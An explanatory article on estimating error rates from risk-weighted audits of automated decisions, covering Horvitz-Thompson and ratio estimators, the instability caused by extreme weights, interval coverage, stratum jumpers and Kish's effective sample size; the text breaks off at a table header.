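# Extreme weights and defensive mixture sampling in risk-weighted audits of automated decisions

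## How can an audit review risky decisions more often and still estimate the overall error rate?

A risk-weighted audit reviews a sample of decisions and gives those that look most likely to be wrong the highest chance of review. It suits organisations that decide on very large numbers of benefit claims, tax returns or online posts and want the same reviewers to catch mistakes and estimate how many there are in total. Because risky decisions are overrepresented in the sample, the auditor gives each reviewed decision a weight, which is the number of decisions it stands for in the estimate. Some weights can become so large that they make the estimate unstable. Defensive mixture sampling limits the weights by choosing part of the sample with equal chances for every decision.

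### Why organisations check by sample

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions pays around 24.3 million people, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). Checking one claim properly usually means interviewing the claimant and comparing the answers with the department's files, which is too much work to do for every claim each year. For its 2026 estimates, the department sampled 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, according to its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). It estimated from this sample that it had overpaid 3.2% of its benefit spending, or £9.9 billion.

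Online platforms face even larger volumes. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, and that its automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, measures the accuracy of its removals by having people label samples, as its *Precision metric* describes. About one removal in ten was a mistake, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains how the company combines the measured rate with the volume of content it acted on, so that labels on a modest number of posts give an estimate of all wrongful removals.

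Estimating the number of errors is a different job from finding them, and organisations often run the two separately. In the British department's Targeted Case Review programme, staff check existing claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and correct the errors they find. They had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The sample used to measure error in the same benefit contains 3,998 claims.

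The 1.15 million reviews do not necessarily give a better estimate of the overall error rate than the small random sample, because the error rate among reviewed claims depends on which claims were picked. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, while the random sample gave an estimate of 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims for 2026. The gap between these figures doesn't show which estimate is better, since the years differ and the definitions may too. Without knowing how the detection programme picked its cases, we cannot tell whether its figure is too high or too low for the whole caseload.

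The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps the same separation. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), which has co-authors from the agency, describes a random sample of roughly 15,000 returns a year that the IRS uses to estimate the "tax gap" between what people owe and what they pay. The IRS also audits returns that look likely to yield money, but it does not use those results to estimate the part of the tax gap that comes from misreported individual income. Critics have attacked the random audits because they fall on many taxpayers who did nothing wrong, while the risk-selected audits add nothing to that estimate. Henderson and colleagues therefore examine whether one sample could do both jobs. It can if the organisation knows the chance each decision had of being reviewed.

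### An invented example

Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 automated decisions and can review 1,000 of them. A model first gives each decision a risk score, which is meant to be higher when the decision is more likely to be wrong. The organisation uses the scores to split the decisions into a high-risk group of 5,000 and a low-risk group of 95,000. Nobody knows it yet, but 20% of the high-risk decisions and 0.2% of the low-risk ones are wrong. The organisation randomly picks 950 decisions to review from the high-risk group and 50 from the low-risk group.

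| | High-risk | Low-risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 190 | 1,190 |
| Reviews | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.19 | about 0.0005 | |
| Weight | about 5.3 | 1,900 | |
| Errors found, on average | 190 | 0.1 | 190.1 |

The true error rate is 1,190 in 100,000, or 1.19%. Every number here is made up, but the same example will serve throughout.

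The inclusion probability of a decision is the chance, fixed before the draw, that the auditor selects it for review. It is 950/5,000, or 19%, for a high-risk decision and 50/95,000, or one in 1,900, for a low-risk one. A reviewed decision's weight is one divided by its inclusion probability, which is the number of decisions it represents on average. In the example in Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation*, a unit with a 1 in 50 chance of selection represents 50 units of the population on average. In the audit example, each reviewed low-risk decision represents 1,900 decisions, including itself, and each reviewed high-risk decision represents about five.

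The naive estimate of the error rate is the share of reviewed decisions that turn out wrong. The reviewers find about 190 errors in 1,000 reviews, which gives 19%, sixteen times the true rate. This figure is useless as an estimate for all decisions because 95% of the reviews went to a group that makes up 5% of the decisions. Henderson and colleagues make the same distinction in their tax data, where the unweighted mean describes the taxpayers in the sample and the weighted mean describes all taxpayers.

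With the weights, each of the 190 errors from the high-risk group counts as about 5.3 errors, for a total of 1,000. The low-risk group contributes 0.1 errors on average, each counted as 1,900, which adds 190. The weighted total therefore averages 1,190, the true number of errors.

### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

This way of adding up has a name, after the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952. Write N for the number of all decisions, πᵢ for the inclusion probability of decision i, and yᵢ for the result of a review, which is 1 if decision i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

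HT = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, with the sum running over the reviewed decisions.

In words: add up the weights of the reviewed decisions that proved wrong, and divide by the number of all decisions.

The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn equals the true error rate. The proof takes two lines. Let δᵢ be 1 if the draw selects decision i and 0 if it does not, a device that the survey-sampling text *Chapter 4 Unequal probability sampling* also uses. With E for the average over all possible draws, and sums that now run over all N decisions:

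E(δᵢ) = πᵢ, since δᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise.

E(HT) = (1/N) × Σ E(δᵢ) × yᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ, which is the true error rate.

A rarely selected decision seldom enters the sum but counts for proportionally more when it does, so its inclusion probability cancels out of its expected contribution to the estimate.

The result holds even if the risk scores are wrong, because the scores affect only the inclusion probabilities, which cancel out in the proof whatever their values. Suppose the model in the example were worthless and both groups had the same error rate of 1.19%. The high-risk group would then contain 59.5 errors and the low-risk group 1,130.5, and the weighted sum would still average 1,190. However, the organisation's 1,000 reviews would catch about 12 errors instead of 190.

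Pinterest relies on this property. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a daily sample of the platform's content to estimate how many views went to material that breaks its rules. Risk scores from the platform's safety models influence which items are sampled but never determine whether an item breaks the rules. According to the paper, outdated scores can widen the confidence intervals, the ranges published around an estimate, without biasing the estimate.

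### What the proof requires

The proof divides by πᵢ, so every decision needs an inclusion probability above zero. If the organisation in the example reviewed only high-risk decisions, the 190 errors in the low-risk group could never enter the sum, and the estimate would average 1.00% however many decisions it reviewed. Dobi and colleagues guard against this by including a small constant in the formula that sets each item's chance of selection, so that even items with very low scores have some chance of review.

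In practice, some cases still cannot be sampled. The Department for Work and Pensions cannot review claims that last only a few weeks, because drawing and preparing the sample takes too long. It assumes that these claims have the same error rate as the rest, then tests how much the estimate would change if they did not. For Universal Credit, an error rate twice as high among new claims would raise the estimated overpayment rate by 0.3 percentage points, and a rate half as high would lower it by 0.2. This approach is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about how different the unseen cases could be, and the sample provides no evidence about that.

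The auditor must also know each decision's actual probability of being selected for review. If a reviewer swaps a tedious case for an easier one, those probabilities change, but the formula still uses the planned ones.

The reviewers' verdicts also have to be right, because weighting corrects only for how decisions were selected. When errors are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of correct decisions can greatly inflate the estimate. If the reviewers in the example caught every real error but also flagged 1% of the correct decisions, the estimate would average about 2.2% instead of 1.19%. The labellers who check Meta's removals sometimes make mistakes, and the company may have two people label an item and a third settle disagreements.

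### The ratio estimator

A close relative divides by something else. The ratio estimator, also known as the Hájek or self-normalised estimator, takes the same sum of weights for the wrong decisions and divides it by the sum of all weights in the sample:

Ratio = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ), with both sums running over the reviewed decisions.

The lower sum estimates N. In the running example, the two estimators agree because 950 weights of 5,000/950 and 50 weights of 1,900 always add up to 100,000. They can differ when the number of reviews in each group varies by chance, as it does when a system makes a separate random choice for each decision as it comes in. If such a system reviews 60 low-risk decisions instead of 50, along with the usual 950 high-risk ones, the weights add up to 119,000. If every decision were wrong, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator would then give an error rate of 119%, and the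 ratio estimator would give 100%.

A small simulation in *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2025) shows the same thing with data on Belgian municipalities. It gives every municipality the same value, so the true total is 1,767, and draws ten samples of 20 with unequal probabilities. The ratio estimator gives 1,767 each time, while the Horvitz-Thompson estimates average 1,575.

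The ratio estimator is steadier but slightly biased, because the average of a ratio is not in general the ratio of the averages. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, call it "approximately unbiased" and, following a standard textbook, list the cases in which it has the lower variance. These include designs where the sample size varies and designs where large values go with small inclusion probabilities. An audit meets the second condition only if its risk scores are bad enough that errors fall among the decisions it seldom reviews. Of the two estimators, only the ratio estimator can be used when N is unknown. Most audits of automated decisions can get N from the logs, and for them the choice of estimator matters less than the choice of inclusion probabilities.

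### Right on average, and right this time

If the auditor repeated the audit many times on the same 100,000 decisions, drawing a fresh sample each time, the estimates would differ. Bias is the gap between their average and the true error rate. Variance measures their spread as the average squared distance from their average. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is the typical distance of an estimate from that average. It is easier to interpret than the variance because it is in the same units as the error rate.

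An estimate can be biased even if it varies little between audits. The unweighted rate in the example has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so nearly every audit would produce a rate between 16% and 22%, far from the true error rate. More reviews with the same allocation would reduce the variation but not the bias.

Random variation between samples matters even in careful official work. The estimated overpayment rate for Universal Credit, which costs £79 billion a year, fell from 9.5% to 8.5% between 2025 and 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions does not count the fall as statistically significant, because samples of the size used can differ by that much through chance alone.

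An unbiased estimator is correct on average over every sample the auditor could have drawn, but the auditor draws only one, and the estimate from that sample can be far off. Even the average over the ten Belgian samples was 11% too low with an unbiased estimator. For an extreme case, suppose an estimator returns 0% or 2.38% on the toss of a coin. Its average is 1.19%, the true error rate in the running example, so it is unbiased, but every audit would miss the true rate by 1.19 percentage points. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is much better than a coin toss when the inclusion probabilities are moderate. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* warns, however, that its variance becomes large when some of them are tiny, and a probability of one in 1,900 is small enough for this to be a concern.

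## What happens when errors occur among decisions rated low risk?

In the running example, 190 low-risk decisions are wrong, and each has a 1 in 1,900 chance of being reviewed. With only 50 low-risk reviews, an audit usually finds none of these errors. When it does find one, that error's weight adds 1.9 percentage points to the estimate, which is more than the true error rate of 1.19%.

### The same audit, repeated

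Each review of a low-risk decision has a 99.8% chance of finding no error, so the chance that all 50 find none is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90.5%. The table shows typical results from repeated audits of the same decisions. Its last column gives the usual 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors and should contain the true rate in 95% of audits.

| Low-risk errors found | Share of audits | Typical estimate | Usual 95% interval |
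|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 2.9% | −0.8% to 6.6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4.8% | −0.4% to 10.0% |

The estimator is unbiased, so the estimates average out to the true error rate of 1.19%, but only about one audit in twenty comes within 0.1 percentage points of it. Those audits miss the low-risk errors entirely and come close only because they happen to draw unusually many wrong decisions from the high-risk group.

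The pattern would confuse anyone who followed the audit over time. Suppose the organisation audited a new batch of 100,000 decisions every month and the error rates never changed. In about 70% of years, the estimate would jump from about 1% to about 3% at least once. Managers would look for a cause and perhaps change something. The next month's estimate would most likely be back at about 1%, so any change would seem to have worked.

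### Where the variance comes from

The variance is easiest to derive for a system that makes a separate random choice for each decision. The selection indicator δᵢ then has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). A wrong decision contributes δᵢ/πᵢ to the weighted sum, and dividing by πᵢ divides the variance by πᵢ², which leaves (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ. Correct decisions contribute nothing. Because the choices are independent, the variances add up:

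Var(HT) = (1/N²) × Σ (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ, with the sum running over all wrong decisions, reviewed or not.

Each wrong high-risk decision adds 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, to this sum, and each wrong low-risk decision adds 1,899. The 1,000 high-risk errors contribute about 4,260 in total, and the 190 low-risk errors contribute about 360,800. The square root of the sum is 604 decisions, a standard error of 0.60 percentage points. If every decision had the same 1% chance of review, each of the 1,190 errors would add 99, and the standard error would be 0.34 percentage points.

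The running example fixes the number of reviews in each group, which changes the formula slightly. For a group with N_g decisions, n_g reviews and an error rate of p_g, the contribution to the variance is very nearly

(N_g/N)² × (1 − n_g/N_g) × p_g(1 − p_g)/n_g.

The square root of this is the standard error, which is 0.06 points for the high-risk group and 0.60 for the low-risk group. The two groups' variances add, so the standard error of the whole estimate is the square root of 0.06² + 0.60², which rounds to 0.60. A simple random sample of 1,000 decisions still has a standard error of 0.34.

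An auditor who ignored the risk scores would therefore measure the error rate with little more than half the standard error of the running example's allocation of 950 high-risk and 50 low-risk reviews (the "concentrated design"). For the audit's other purpose, finding errors, the concentrated design works well and finds sixteen times as many. But 99% of the variance in its estimate comes from the low-risk group, which gets 5% of the reviews, so extra reviews in the high-risk group barely help. Even reviewing all 5,000 high-risk decisions would only reduce the standard error from 0.603 to 0.600 percentage points.

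### Why a clean result looks precise

The auditor has to estimate the variance from the same sample. With independent selection, the standard estimate adds up (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ² over the wrong decisions that the reviewers found, and divides by N². This estimate is also right only on average. In 90% of audits, the reviewers find no low-risk errors, so the estimated variance of the low-risk part is zero. When they find one, the estimate is ten times the true value.

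If the low-risk reviews found no errors, the auditor would report an error rate of about 1.0%, plus or minus 0.11 points. That margin reflects only the uncertainty about the high-risk group. A calculation over all possible combinations of high-risk and low-risk errors shows that the usual 95% interval contains the true rate in 19.7% of audits. Nearly half of those audits found a low-risk error and got an interval several points wide that extends below zero. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, call such negative values perverse. When the interval misses the true rate, it almost always lies entirely below it.

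Accountants met this problem in the late 1950s, when they began to consider using samples to estimate the total misstatement in a company's books. Kenneth Stringer, of the firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, brought it to statisticians in 1963, according to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a review from the 1980s. Most items in a company's books are correct. The review explains that a sample without errors gives an estimated standard deviation of zero, and that intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable when errors are rare. Sitek (2024) repeats the warning.

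The review describes a test in which John Neter and James Loebbecke built four populations from real company accounts and varied the error rates. From each version they drew 600 samples of 100 items and calculated intervals that should have contained the true value 95.4% of the time. One common method scales up the average error per sampled item to the whole population. At an error rate of 0.5%, its intervals contained the true value in only 21% to 31% of samples, depending on the population. Neter and Loebbecke also tried selecting items in proportion to their recorded value, which is close to what a risk-weighted audit does. In one population, this lowered the share of intervals containing the true value to 5% at the same error rate, and the share was still only 77% when 30% of the items were wrong.

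Larger samples help, but slowly. The same review reports calculations by Frost and Tamura in which all errors are overstatements and 1% of items are wrong. The true error should exceed the upper limit of a 95% interval 2.5% of the time, but it did so 48.5% of the time with samples of 100 items and 14.4% of the time with samples of 800. The true error almost never fell below the lower limit, but an organisation that wants to know how bad its error rate might be needs a reliable upper limit.

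These intervals are still widely used. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* reports that the American Community Survey, the largest household sample survey in the United States, uses the plus-or-minus method, and warns of marked under-coverage for small proportions. The method works well when each part of the sample contains plenty of errors, but in the running example the part with the large weights contains only 0.1 errors on average.

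Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that people who evaluate their own document search also have an incentive to take a smaller sample, because it is less likely to turn up a document they missed. The paper studies searches for lawsuits, where reviewers check samples to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search has found. In one example, the search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and leaves 3,000 more in a pile of 100,000, so recall is 25%. If reviewers check 100 documents from that pile, about one time in twenty they find nothing relevant and estimate recall at 100%.

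The running example creates the same temptation. If the organisation cut the low-risk reviews from 50 to 10 and moved the other 40 to the high-risk group, 98% of audits would find no low-risk error, up from 90%. Nearly every report would give an estimate of 1.0% with a margin of about 0.11 points, even though the real standard error would have risen from 0.60 to 1.34 points. A team could make this change without intending to mislead anyone if it judged its sampling plan by the margin of error in its own reports, which would shrink slightly.

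### Limits that allow for unseen errors

Fifty reviews can find no errors even when the error rate is quite high. If 5.8% of the low-risk decisions were wrong, 50 reviews would still find no errors one time in twenty, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The exact upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore 5.8%, or about 5,500 wrong decisions among the 95,000, compared with a true number of 190.

No other analysis of the same 50 reviews can lower this limit and keep the guarantee. Suppose a method gave an upper limit of 4% after 50 clean reviews. If the true error rate were 5%, all 50 reviews would be clean 7.7% of the time, so the limit would be too low more often than the 5% the guarantee allows. Lowering the limit requires either more reviews of low-risk decisions or outside knowledge about how often such decisions are wrong.

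The auditor can calculate an upper limit for the overall error rate by adding exact limits for the two groups, weighted by group size. Each group's limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that either is too low is at most 5%. If the reviewers find 190 errors in the high-risk group and none in the low-risk group, the upper limits are 22.7% and 7.1%, and the overall limit is 7.9%. A uniform sample of 1,000 decisions with 12 errors would give a limit of 1.9%.

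Adding the two groups' separate limits gives a somewhat higher total than necessary, because both error rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once. *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (2019) deals with tighter intervals for two groups combined. Such an interval would help little in the running example, because the low-risk group's limit of 5.8% alone adds 5.5 points to the overall limit.

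The largest weight matters most. After a set of clean reviews, the upper limit on the number of unseen errors is roughly three times the weight of each review, whatever the size of the group. At a weight of 1,900, that limit is 5,700 errors. For 50 clean reviews at a weight of 100, as in the uniform sample, it is about 300. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes a similar rule for money. If no item can be wrong by more than its recorded value, auditors can get an upper limit on the total error by multiplying the upper limit for the share of wrong items by the number of items and by the largest recorded value. This limit is valid but can be far too high, because it treats every error as the largest possible one.

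More general methods depend on the largest weight as well. A bound by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, only the range of values that each observation can take. In an audit, a review contributes either 0 or its weight divided by N. With wᵢ for the weight of review i, the margin for a 95% interval is

√( ½ × ln(2/0.05) × Σ (wᵢ/N)² ), with the sum running over all reviews, including those that found no error.

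This comes to 18 percentage points in the concentrated design and 4.3 in a uniform sample of 1,000. The bound is always valid, but it is almost useless here because both margins are much wider than the exact limits. They are wider because the bound does not account for errors being rare. It also does not narrow when reviews find no errors.

Newer work improves on this. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (2026) covers uniform samples from a fixed, finite population, as in each group of the running example. For values from a finite list, such as right and wrong, it derives a minimum width for any interval with guaranteed coverage and uses that result to build a new interval. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) handles unequal probabilities. Its intervals remain valid however often the auditor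 looks at them, so an auditor can choose a confidence level and a maximum width, then keep reviewing until the interval is narrow enough. With weights like those in the concentrated design, that could take many more than 50 low-risk reviews.

Survey statisticians have mostly tried to adapt the exact limits for simple random samples. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* notes that these limits do not carry over directly to weighted data and proposes a modification named after its authors, Korn and Graubard. The modification finds the size of the uniform sample that would have the same estimated variance, then applies the binomial limits to a sample of that size. But the estimated variance is unreliable when the low-risk reviews find no errors. In one published version of the formula, the running example's 1,000 reviews would count as a uniform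 sample of about 18,800, and the interval would run from about 0.9% to 1.15% and miss the true rate.

That version comes from *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* by Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), who tested several methods by simulation. They created populations in which 0.5% or 5% of people had a disease, and surveys with 50 groups of 200 people or 8,000 people with individual weights. They varied how unequal the weights were and whether the cases fell among people with high or low weights. For each set of weights, they simulated 10,000 surveys and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true rate.

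The Korn–Graubard method and another standard method did worse as the weights became more unequal. Their coverage fell below 60% when the disease was very rare, the cases were concentrated at the highest weights, and the standard deviation of the weights was more than four times their mean. In the running example, that ratio is 4.1. The comparison isn't exact, since most errors in the example have low weights, but it suggests that weights this unequal can cause poor coverage in other methods as well as the plain normal interval.

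Bayer and colleagues also tested a method that maintained its coverage in every scenario. To get the upper limit, it adds one hypothetical case to the sample, at the largest weight, and fits a skewed distribution to the result. In the running example, with 190 high-risk errors and no low-risk ones, this gives an interval from 0.9% to 7.6%, which fairly describes what the auditor knows. In the simulations with very unequal weights, the intervals were often two or three times as wide as those of the standard methods, and in some cases they contained the true value nearly 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary.

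The choice of method can greatly change the upper limit calculated from real data. Bayer and colleagues reanalysed a 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies among American adults without a diagnosed infection. For all 8,058 participants, the upper limit on antibody prevalence was 6.7% with the Korn–Graubard method and 7.5% with their own. For the 1,281 Hispanic participants, whose weights were more unequal, the limits were 11.75% and 20.02%. They thought the narrower Korn–Graubard interval might be reasonable for this group because it had performed adequately in simulations with similar weights. An auditor could make the same argument only after simulating an audit in which errors among decisions rated low risk are as rare as the real ones might be.

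Webber recommends a Bayesian method, which starts from a spread of possible error rates and updates it with the sample. He judges it by its average coverage over many plausible situations, which is a weaker guarantee than exact limits give, and it produced accurate intervals in his tests. But coverage can still be poor in particular situations, and an organisation with very few low-risk errors may be in one of them. For high-stakes audits, the exact limits by group seem the better default, even if they are very wide. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* gives the audit of insurance claims as a case where people often want such an upper limit, on the share of claims that an insurer has underpaid.

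### Stratum jumpers

Business surveys have long faced a similar problem. They usually divide firms into groups, called strata, by size and industry, and sample large firms heavily and small ones lightly. Because the register is sometimes wrong or out of date, some firms, called "stratum jumpers", turn out to belong in a different stratum from the one they were assigned. A large firm misfiled among small ones has both a large value and a large weight, so it can dominate the estimate if it is sampled. According to Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont, it is not unusual for 5% to 10% of units to be jumpers. *Influential Observations from Rare Subpopulations in Establishment Surveys* (Eltinge, 2004) lists such misfiling and very unequal selection probabilities among the main sources of influential values.

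For 1985, for example, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sampled corporate returns at rates between 0.35% for the smallest companies and 100% for the largest, so each sampled return in the lowest stratum represented 286 companies. Mulrow and Jones, in *Sampling Administrative Records*, report that 3,449 of the 83,549 sampled returns on the main forms were in the wrong stratum. About three-quarters of these had extra digits in the figure for total assets, often because someone had entered dollars and cents as if they were whole dollars. Digits could also be missing. In one of the paper's illustrations, a company with assets of $24,985,000 appears in the master file with $249,850.

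Most of the mistakes did not harm the estimates. Extra digits made small companies look large, and 2,106 of the misfiled returns were in the top stratum, where every return has a weight of 1 and IRS staff could correct them. Errors in the lowest stratum were more worrying. Only 28 of its 4,955 sampled returns belonged elsewhere, but each had a weight of 286, so together they represented about 8,000 larger companies.

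A misfiled case's weight has to reflect its chance of selection, which came from its original group. Moving the case to its proper group and giving it that group's smaller weight removes the extreme value but makes the weight wrong. In the running example, suppose the auditor decided that every low-risk decision found to be wrong must really have been high-risk, and gave it a weight of 5.3. The errors found would then represent almost none of the low-risk errors that the sample missed, and the estimate would average 1.00% instead of 1.19%.

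In a later IRS study, *An Investigation of Stratification Errors*, Mulrow and Woodburn tested several corrections on an artificial population of about 25,000 companies. They misfiled 1%, 3% or 5% of the companies by adding or dropping two digits, drew 100 samples from each version, and compared the average estimates with the true values. With 3% misfiled, keeping every return's original weight gave an estimate of total assets within 0.03% of the true value. A second method moved the sampled returns to their proper strata and changed the population counts by the same number of returns. This estimate was 3.9% too high, with errors of almost 80% in some upper strata. Scaling up the changes in the counts to allow for misfiled companies outside the sample reduced the overall error to 0.7%.

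Mulrow and Woodburn had results only for bias, and expected any real advantage of the scaled-up correction to show in the variance. So their study confirms that the original weights are right on average, but leaves open how far off a single estimate can be when they are kept. Favre Martinoz and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which is to shrink the most influential values or weights, for example by capping the weights, and accept some bias in return for more stable estimates.

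Errors in a decision audit differ from stratum jumpers in two ways. A wrong low-risk decision isn't necessarily misfiled, since even perfectly calibrated scores would leave 190 errors among the low-risk decisions in the running example. The value of an error is also limited to 1, whereas a misfiled company can have any amount of assets. The worst cases in business statistics therefore can't occur in a decision audit, but the large weight alone is enough to cause problems.

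Misfiling high-risk decisions as low risk increases the standard error. If a data fault put a tenth of the high-risk decisions and a tenth of the high-risk errors in the low-risk group, that group would contain 290 errors instead of 190, and the standard error would rise from 0.60 to about 0.75 points. A misfiled share of one tenth is at the upper end of the range Favre Martinoz and colleagues give for business surveys. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator would remain unbiased, so the average result would not reveal the fault.

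Risk information can also go out of date. Some business surveys keep part of their sample for a second year to measure change. *Comparison of the conditional bias and Kokic and Bell methods* explains that the retained firms keep their original weights, which may no longer suit them if they have grown or shrunk. An organisation that reviews decisions several months after scoring them could have the same problem.

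Some surveys place a large part of their sample in the wrong stratum. Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues (2021), in *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata*, examined a survey that used hospital records to select more patients from ethnic minorities. The records matched respondents' own descriptions for only 53% of those listed as Hispanic and 28% of those listed as "Other". The mismatches were also related to trust in the healthcare system, which the survey was measuring.

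The researchers then simulated samples of 2,500 people from a population of 100,000 and estimated how trust varied between ethnic groups, with and without the sampling weights. When the misfiling was unrelated to trust, the unweighted analysis was unbiased and more precise. When the two were related, only the weighted analysis gave valid results. A decision audit is in the second situation because its risk scores are supposed to be related to whether a decision is wrong, so it can't avoid the instability by leaving the weights out.

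Smoothing the weights (replacing them with less variable ones) has the same problem. *Estimation of Domain Means from Business Surveys* (Xu, Landsman and Graubard, 2021) simulated surveys with stratum jumpers and firms that did not respond. Smoothed weights worked well when the weights were unrelated to the quantity of interest, but could produce marked bias otherwise.

Survey designers can also plan for some firms being placed in the wrong stratum. *A generalization of the Lavallée and Hidiroglou algorithm for stratification* (Rivest, 2003) adapts a standard method for choosing strata and sample sizes for use with registers that are right for most firms but badly wrong for a few. Bocci (2006) describes a simpler precaution in the redesign of a Canadian workplace survey. The designers set a minimum sampling fraction for the strata so that no firm could have a very large weight, even if it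 was in the wrong stratum.

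## How many equally weighted reviews is a risk-weighted audit worth?

The designers of the Canadian workplace survey limited the weights, but a limit alone doesn't show how much a given set of weights reduces precision. Survey statisticians usually measure that reduction with a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, which converts a weighted sample into a number of equally weighted observations. For the 1,000 reviews in the concentrated design, the formula gives about 55, but the estimate is actually as precise as one from about 323 uniformly sampled reviews. The numbers differ because Kish's formula uses only the weights and doesn't account for where the errors are.

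### Kish's effective sample size

Take n reviews with outcomes yᵢ and fixed weights wᵢ. Their weighted mean is Σwᵢyᵢ/Σwᵢ, which is the ratio estimator. Assume that the outcomes are unrelated to the weights and to each other, and that they all have the same variance σ². Multiplying an outcome by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so

Var(weighted mean) = σ² × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)².

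The plain mean of m equally weighted outcomes has a variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

This m is the Kish effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) give the same derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* and credit it to a textbook by Owen.

In the running example, the weights add up to 100,000. The 950 high-risk reviews contribute about 26,000 to the sum of the squared weights, and the 50 low-risk reviews contribute 180.5 million. Dividing 100,000² by that sum gives 55.4, so the audit is worth about 55 equally weighted reviews. This is close to the number of low-risk reviews because those 50 reviews have 95% of the total weight.

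The formula has a second form, which uses the coefficient of variation (CV) of the weights, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean. The average squared weight equals the squared mean times 1 + CV². Substituting this into the formula gives

m = n / (1 + CV²).

The weights in the example have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 413, so 1 + CV² is 18.05 and 1,000/18.05 is again 55.4. The quantity 1 + CV² is the design effect from weighting, the factor by which unequal weights multiply the variance under Kish's assumptions. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a survey-weighting package for the programming language R, gives both forms as a standard check on precision.

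Pollsters widen their margins of error by substituting the effective sample size for the actual one in the usual standard error formula, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) explains. An auditor who did this after finding no low-risk errors would report 1.0% plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. That margin is too wide, since the real standard error of 0.60 points corresponds to a margin of 1.2 points, but it is much safer to report than the 0.11 points that the usual method gives for the same sample.

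### Where the errors are

The assumption of equal variances is badly wrong in this audit. An outcome with error rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 in the high-risk group and about 0.002 in the low-risk group, a ratio of 80 to 1. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for adjusting biased samples, warns that Kish's formula may fail when outcomes have different variances. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, call the formula a good approximation when the variable behind the weights is only weakly associated with the outcome, but risk scores are designed to be strongly associated with it.

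The variance-equivalent sample size does not need that assumption. It is the size of a uniform sample that would give the same variance as the actual design. A uniform sample of m decisions has a variance of very nearly 0.0119 × 0.9881/m, and the concentrated design has a variance of 0.00003635 (the square of its standard error, 0.603 percentage points). These are equal when m is about 323. The large weights increase the variance less than Kish's formula implies because 1,000 of the 1,190 errors have weights of only 5.3.

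Now suppose that the risk scores were uninformative and both groups had an error rate of 1.19%. The standard error would rise to 1.46 points, and the variance-equivalent sample size would fall to 55. Kish's figure therefore describes how the design would perform with uninformative scores. This is close to the worst case here, because even if all 1,190 errors were in the low-risk group, the design would still be worth about 53 uniform reviews.

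Kish's figure assumes that outcomes are unrelated to the weights, but in that case nobody would need to weight them. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, points out that an unweighted estimate would then do as well or better. If the scores were worthless, the plain share of errors among the 1,000 reviews would be unbiased and have a standard error of about 0.34 points. The auditor weights the reviews as a precaution, without knowing how good the scores are, and Kish's figure shows how much precision is lost when the weighting turns out to be unnecessary.

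The effective sample size also doesn't account for bias, as Little and Vartivarian stress. An auditor who dropped the weights in the running example would have an effective sample size of 1,000 and an estimate of 19%. So a higher effective sample size doesn't by itself mean a better estimate, and it's a poor target for anyone free to change the weights.

The variance-equivalent size is not a good substitute because it depends on the low-risk error rate, which the audit can barely measure. The next table keeps the high-risk error rate at 20% and varies the low-risk rate. Its last row uses the upper limit for the low-risk rate when 50 low-risk reviews find no errors.

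| Low-risk error rate | Overall error rate | Standard error (points) | Variance-equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
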